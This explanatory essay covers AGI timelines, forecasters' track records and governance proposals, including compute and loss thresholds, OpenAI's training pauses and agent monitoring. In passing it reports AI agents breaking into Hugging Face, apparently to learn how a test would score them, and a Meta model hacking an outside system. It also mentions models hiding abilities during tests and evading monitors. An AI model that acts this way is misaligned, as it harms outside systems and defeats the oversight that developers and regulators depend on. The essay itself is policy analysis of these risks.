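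A state might act against a rival before knowing whether the rival's lead in AI would be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They hope the threat would deter such attempts. But a government would have to act before the lead became decisive, perhaps with poor intelligence about the work in its rival's laboratories. Fear of a decisive lead could therefore start a war even if no such lead was possible.

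### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose their influence without a coup, a war or a rebellious machine. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the leverage of being able to strike or resign.

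Competition could shift control from people to AI even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose firms that let AI make most of their decisions grow by 10% a year and the rest grow by 3%. If the AI-run firms start with a tenth of the economy, they will have about 61% of it after 40 years, even though no firm changed its policy. Changes in different parts of society could also reinforce each other. For instance, firms that no longer need workers might use their wealth to lobby for weaker labor protections.

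The rapid spread of AI does not protect against this and may make it worse, because it gives every firm and government a reason to delegate before its rivals do. A more relevant objection is that people would still own property and vote. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians give them a great deal of attention. Norway gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a healthy democracy. Kulveit and colleagues would say that these protections depend on a wider system that still needs people. Norway had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil, and many states that became rich from oil without such institutions are dictatorships.

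People would also have decades to notice and object, and well-aligned AI could warn them. In principle, this makes gradual disempowerment easier to prevent than a sudden takeover. But a country that held back might fall behind the others, so people could see the problem clearly and still fail to agree on a solution. The argument that people could lose influence this way is fairly strong, but the claim that they could never get it back is much more speculative, since it assumes that no later government or popular movement could reverse the change.

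### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever choose to hand such decisions to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Wang and Altman both supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

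Amodei denied holding the view. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All three men run or help run competing companies, and each has an interest in appearing more trustworthy than the others. Their public positions are closer than the headline suggests, since none of them advocates letting AI govern.

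Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for other work. Setting interest rates, deciding who gets a visa and choosing military targets are all tasks, and such tasks make up much of what a government does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could hand itself over through thousands of them without anyone choosing to be governed by AI. It may therefore matter more whether people can reverse a handover. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can return to the old system the same week, but a country that had let AI run its tax office, courts and army for twenty years might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do the work.

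## What forecasters expect, and how they have done

The sooner AGI arrives, the more depends on present decisions. A new treaty or regulator can take ten years to set up. If AGI arrives in 2050, governments could start in 2035 and still have time to fix a poor first attempt. If it arrives in 2028, they would have to rely on the laws, institutions and safety methods that exist now or that they can improvise, and the people who currently run governments and AI companies would make most of the important choices.

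### Dates and milestones

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives his own estimate from public data. Lifland and colleagues updated the AI Futures Project's dates after METR's report on Anthropic.

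| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
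| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
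| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

The experts' forecast is more cautious than the date 2050 suggests. It is the middle date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. Even so, there is a case for starting work on safeguards early. If a safeguard takes ten years to build, the chance that AGI arrives first is less than 20% if work begins in 2027 and about 40% if it begins in 2040.

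The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time people take to recognise it. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. It asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. An answer of 30% could mean a 30% chance that everyone would choose a given scenario, or certainty that 30% of them would. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

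Much of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before its date for AGI. Clark's milestone also covers only one field, AI research. He thinks this research is mostly unglamorous engineering, in which people make a system larger, see what breaks and repair it, so AI could automate it without having radical new ideas. Such an AI might still be mediocre at legal work, or too expensive for most firms. Someone could therefore agree with both Clark and the panel if they thought automated AI research would take a long time to produce AI that can do everything else.

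Different milestones can't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, because forecasters at the project give up to a 65% chance that AI will arrive before 2028 that would have to outperform the panel's AGI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which may explain some of the gap, since the panel wasn't asked to assume this. But most of it is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve, especially once AI does the research.

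Forecasters who share a model can also disagree widely. In August, Lifland and colleagues each estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident only that it would happen by October 2070. Less than three months later, both thought AI would probably automate research as well in 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied, and they have not worked out why. They were right to revise their forecasts after such a surprise, but this large a revision relies on one report, and their dates could move back if it is wrong.

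Anthropic's staff and the public differ most about the future of their own work. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff see stronger models earlier, but they also do the kind of work AI is best at, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that it covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. When the pollsters repeated the questions with other adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%.

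80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecasters, found that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none was especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, because forecasters who can predict that they will soon choose an earlier date should choose it now.

### How forecasts of capability have done

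Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
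| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic about AI than most on both benchmarks, but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen months.

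The last row of the table refers to problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, the first AI solution came in September 2026, when OpenAI published one for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

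Todd attributes his own errors partly to how he read benchmark scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects two more points each year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

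These misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence about forecasters' skill than the same number of independent misses would be. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so anyone who leaned towards high numbers did well on nearly every question, whether or not they understood why. A period of slower progress would be a better test of which forecasters understood the trend.

Some forecasts of capability have been too high. In spring 2026, Todd expected Claude Mythos to have a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The errors also depend on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected it to be four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks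 inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

Optimists do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site had settled five predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and five is a tiny sample. One that failed was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing that share of Anthropic's code by September 2026, so at his own company he was wrong mainly about the date.

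Another of Anthropic's predictions can soon be checked. The company expected "powerful AI", roughly as Amodei described it in his 2024 essay, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true.

### The grading of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to grade than most because its predictions were unusually specific. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's easiest predictions, those for mid-2025, were running about a month late. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them.

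An average like this can hide large errors. In the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic of the earlier 65% grade pointed out that AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Revenue has since passed the prediction. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. The research speed-up is much harder to measure than revenue, but the November estimate from METR's report puts it ahead of the scenario too, only months after it had been the weakest measure. Either AI's help with research grew extremely quickly or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

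The scenario was less accurate on politics. In it, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues have seen no sign of this. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error because the survey they chose to track it showed no increase, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

### Whether that record carries over to social effects

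Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and they were right. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect decades of slow adoption could both have predicted this, so it is weak evidence of which group understands the economy better. Three of the AI Forecast Ledger's four misses involved changes in how people work, including Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. On one measure, adoption slightly exceeded expectations. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%.

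Forecasts of AI's largest social effects can't be checked for years. The panel's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their answers imply a lower chance, roughly 20%, of AGI by about the same date, so some of them seem to think AI could be that important without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Their average rating of AI's likely importance has risen slightly since 2025.

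Forecasters who have predicted AI capability well deserve some trust on social effects, because those effects depend partly on capability. Anyone who expected little change by 2030 because they thought AI couldn't do original mathematics needs to reconsider. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and workers linked the automation of their own jobs to higher unemployment in very similar ways. If the staff are right about capability, that shared reasoning implies more unemployment than the public expects. But both groups could be wrong about the link. In 2016, someone could have predicted the progress of machine translation perfectly and still been wrong about the number of human translators.

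Forecasting skill may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, which already puts Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction about forecasting in doubt. He says researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters handle other questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many questions about AI's social effects are of this kind. For example, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about what would follow from several hypothetical results. Such answers are useful for planning, but nobody can score them if the hypothetical result never occurs.

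### Probabilities of catastrophe

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene, while Irving gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. Surveys have produced much lower figures. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both took place before the advances of the past three years.

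These numbers describe different events. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if it is built, should answer 30% to a question about extinction by 2100. MIRI's figure also depends on what governments do.

The lowest estimate comes from the kind of forecaster who has underestimated AI progress most. If these forecasters chose a low number because they thought dangerous AI was far away, their record is a reason to raise it. But their record of predicting benchmark results is little evidence either way if they chose it because they were confident that people would keep control. Similarly, people who correctly predicted rapid progress have not shown that they are right about what a superintelligence would want.

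It will also take a long time to learn from experience which forecasters are right. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of human extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the evidence favours the second person by only about two to one (0.99/0.5), and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

Such probabilities are therefore rough statements of belief. Averaging MIRI's 90% with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 45%, which neither group believes. But the numbers can still help with decisions that would be the same across most of the range of estimates. Even at 0.38%, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save about three million lives in expectation, so it would be worth taking if it were cheap. Whether to halt AI development for ten years, perhaps delaying cures for major diseases, depends much more on which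 estimate is closest to the truth.

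## What follows for governance and safety work now

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it might prevent multiplied by how much it lowers the chance of that loss. When the loss would be ten times as large, the same precaution is worth taking even if it lowers that chance by only a tenth as much.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the agents themselves. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running agents, so that monitoring them costs $2 billion. If the worst likely accident would do $200 billion of damage, monitoring has to lower the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point to be worth the money. If a successor system could do $2 trillion of damage, lowering the chance by a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

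The developer's own calculation would be different. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it only $20 billion of the $200 billion, monitoring would have to lower the chance by ten percentage points to pay for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms want to avoid expensive mistakes, but only to the extent that firms bear the expense themselves. The losses that fall on others are a reason for regulation or liability, even if every company acts sensibly in its own interest.

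### Where the calculation misleads

The least certain number is usually how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, but seldom how much a particular law would change that. If the possible loss is large enough, people can justify almost any policy with an invented number. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, and people could use that figure to defend either a worldwide ban on AI research or building AI faster, before a dictatorship does. It helps to ask whether a precaution would still be worth taking if its effect were a tenth of the estimate. Monitoring thought to lower the risk by one percentage point would just pass this test if the possible loss were $2 trillion, but fail if it were $200 billion.

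The downsides of a precaution include what people lose by waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived, delaying it for a year would mean a million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000. But it would do far more harm than good if it only prevented a $200 billion cyberattack. People who disagree about a pause may therefore have different dangers in mind.

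Some precautions lower one risk but raise another. If a government lets only three companies train the strongest models, fewer criminals will get hold of one, but those companies and that government will gain power over everyone else. Suppose the rule lowers the chance of a mass attack by two percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent seizure of power by one percentage point. The rule would do more harm than good if the seizure of power were more than twice as bad as the attack.

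### Why irreversibility favours acting early

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $10 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of being unsafe and doing $90 billion of damage. Releasing it now is worth nothing on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0), the same as never releasing it. But if the developer can find out whether the model is safe by waiting a year, at a cost of $1 billion, and then release it only if it is, waiting is worth $8 billion on average (0.9 × 10 − 1). The developer should wait, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

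If the developer could withdraw the model after only $5 billion of damage if it proved dangerous, releasing it at once would be worth $8.5 billion, slightly more than waiting. People can learn from the release itself when they can undo a mistake, but otherwise they have to learn beforehand, which means acting while the evidence is still incomplete.

This argument holds only if people learn something during the wait. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense because researchers would have learned little from it. The models of the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

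Precautions can be hard to reverse too. An agency set up to license AI models may outlast the danger that justified it. According to Lawfare, Amodei himself has said that anyone looking for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence that there is none. Legislators could therefore write a law that expires unless they renew it, or that specifies which results would justify relaxing it.

### Four possible triggers

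Legislators may not have time to write a rule once the danger is clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. One solution is to agree on the rule early and have it take effect when a measurable event occurs.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier AI law applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and the chips and electricity needed for a very large run are hard to hide. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws depend on progress coming from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch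 AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that regulators often don't count the computing power used to generate training data or to train a small model on a larger one's answers.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take about 10²⁵ in 15 months. California's threshold may already be too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far less. These included models that were the most capable in the world when they came out.

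OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because of the model's test results and experts' assessment of them. Tests can detect a dangerous ability however the developer produced it, but not one that nobody thought to test for or that the model hides because it recognises the test. Testing also comes late, because the model must already exist.

Test scores are better suited to setting a limit on AI capability than to controlling how fast it grows. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a higher score on a good mathematics test probably means someone is better at mathematics, but a score 50% higher doesn't mean they are 50% better. A rule that stops development at a score of 170 only requires higher scores to mean greater ability, while a rule that allows ten points of progress a year also requires ten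 points to always mean the same amount of progress.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used **a declaration of AGI** as a trigger until the companies dropped it, and a 2025 version required an independent panel to verify any declaration. A declaration could in principle reflect a breadth of ability that narrower tests miss. But a company chooses when to make one and has a lot of money at stake. A model can also become dangerous before it is declared AGI, as Astra did in hacking while experts were still arguing about whether it qualified. A declaration looks like the weakest of the four triggers, and *AGI is not a milestone* concludes that it should change nothing for businesses, regulators or safety teams.

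Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, when he published OpenAI's loss data in November. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so it avoids the main weakness of a computation threshold, which misses better algorithms. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss for that reason. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

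### Kaplan's objections to loss

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December but raised three objections (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The first is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
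|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero. The penalty −ln *p* is then infinite whenever a Z appears in the text, which makes the average loss infinite too, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

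The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this concern because the agents were mostly looking for information about how a test would score them.

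These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. He had already named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, as well as comparing companies that use different test texts. Kaplan wants developers to track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The disagreement between the two companies is therefore mostly about how much weight to give loss.

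Combining triggers, so that either one can stop a model, would catch more of the dangerous models. If each of two triggers misses 30% of them, and the triggers' errors are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. Combining triggers would also cause more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 10% of harmless models, the two together will stop 19%.

### The first cases of pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safeguards keep up. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

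OpenAI's two-week pause slowed progress in capabilities very little. If a capability index rises by 15 points a year, a complete stop for two weeks holds it back by about 0.6 points, and this stop was only partial. The work OpenAI did during the pause was more useful. The company cut risky workloads off from the internet and from each other, and extended monitoring to training runs and tests that had gone without it.

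The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the system works as intended, it would cut a delay like the 68 days in the Hugging Face case to about an hour, and greatly reduce the harm agents could do before anyone stopped them.

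OpenAI paused again in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that this pause covered the training and evaluation of the company's top models and came "at a real competitive cost".

That is the main weakness of pacing by one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August because it believed its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The leading companies signed a joint letter supporting pacing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

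### Amodei's plan

By September, Amodei had become convinced that companies needed to slow down. One reason was that AI was speeding up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety promises and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in this way.
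- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This step matters most for the other two, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. It is also the easiest for a company to take alone, since it doesn't require slowing down.

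In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for customers and investors leads to bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A limit on everyone's speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. The limit may still be a good idea, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set it.

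### What happens when a limit ends

During a pause, companies can keep finding better methods without using them, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year under a one-year limit, a company could train a model with six times as much effective computing power on the day the limit ended. That jump might be larger than any people would otherwise have faced. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could make the same jump earlier.

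Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal, which they think would be better than nothing but worse than some alternatives. They argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also limits research into better algorithms, which would reduce the overhang. But inspectors would then have to watch what researchers study, which is far more intrusive than measuring what companies train.

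### What each view recommends

People who expect a runaway acceleration mostly want to stop AI development before the acceleration starts. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement, and Irving and Christiano want a pause. If people get only one chance to get this right, safeguards that rely on correcting mistakes afterwards will not be enough. A treaty banning training runs above a certain size would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, until it covered far more computers than they could watch.

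Those who expect the stakes to rise steeply but without a single threshold tend to favour conditional limits, under which development continues until a trigger requires stronger safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Conditional limits waste less time than a pause if the danger turns out small, but they fail if the trigger comes too late or if companies reinterpret it under pressure.

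Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience by strengthening defences against hacking and other misuse, and support diffusion by helping firms and workers adopt AI safely through training and better digital infrastructure. Their view also weakens Amodei's main argument against a pause. If a lead of a few months matters little, a country that pauses doesn't lose much. But they also see little to gain from a pause, since they expect people to have decades to adjust.

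Critics such as the AI Now Institute want rules for the harm AI already does, and more say for the people affected. Some of these rules would also help against larger dangers. If developers had to pay for the damage their systems cause, the company in the earlier example would have to consider $200 billion in damage instead of $20 billion. Liability can't do this for the very worst outcomes, because the company would be unable to pay or would no longer exist.

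These recommendations conflict most over access to powerful models. Resilience favours giving many people good tools to defend themselves, while conditional limits may require withholding the same tools from almost everyone. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders is a compromise, but it lets a company decide who counts as a defender.

### Measures that several views support

Incident reporting is useful on almost any view of how much successor models would raise the stakes. One company's report can lead others to look for the same problem. Anthropic found breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and in August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks (2026)* reports that an outside testing company had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access. Reporting is also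 cheap. A system that cost $10 million a year would be worth it if it lowered the yearly chance of a $200 billion loss by one in 20,000. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

Another such measure is early warning of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent this process from running without people, Kaplan wants developers to track it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want warning systems, although they doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Epoch AI tested a method that looks for a faster rise in the capability scores of successive models. On simulated data, the method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

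Real warnings would probably come later than this. Three months of progress at double speed equals six months at the old speed, and outsiders can normally score only the models that companies release. Kaplan's data include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the public has never used. 机器之心 reports that the last of them scores well above Fable 5.2. A public index can't include the models that would speed up AI research first. This is a strong argument for having evaluators inside the companies, who could measure those models directly.

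A halt would require both measures, because governments would have to notice violations and would need evidence to persuade each other that a treaty was necessary. Neither measure would satisfy someone who wants a halt.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Most efforts to pace AI development are still voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei says the accord also supports evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Amodei hopes for a much more ambitious agreement on the speed of development.

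In August, US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In November, Amodei outlined a separate US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader system for pacing.

Pachocki's common limits are still a proposal, and he hasn't said who would decide whether a company had complied. Altman has asked the other companies to agree to them. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three approaches that the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace its own work, and even harder to get every leading developer to agree on a method.
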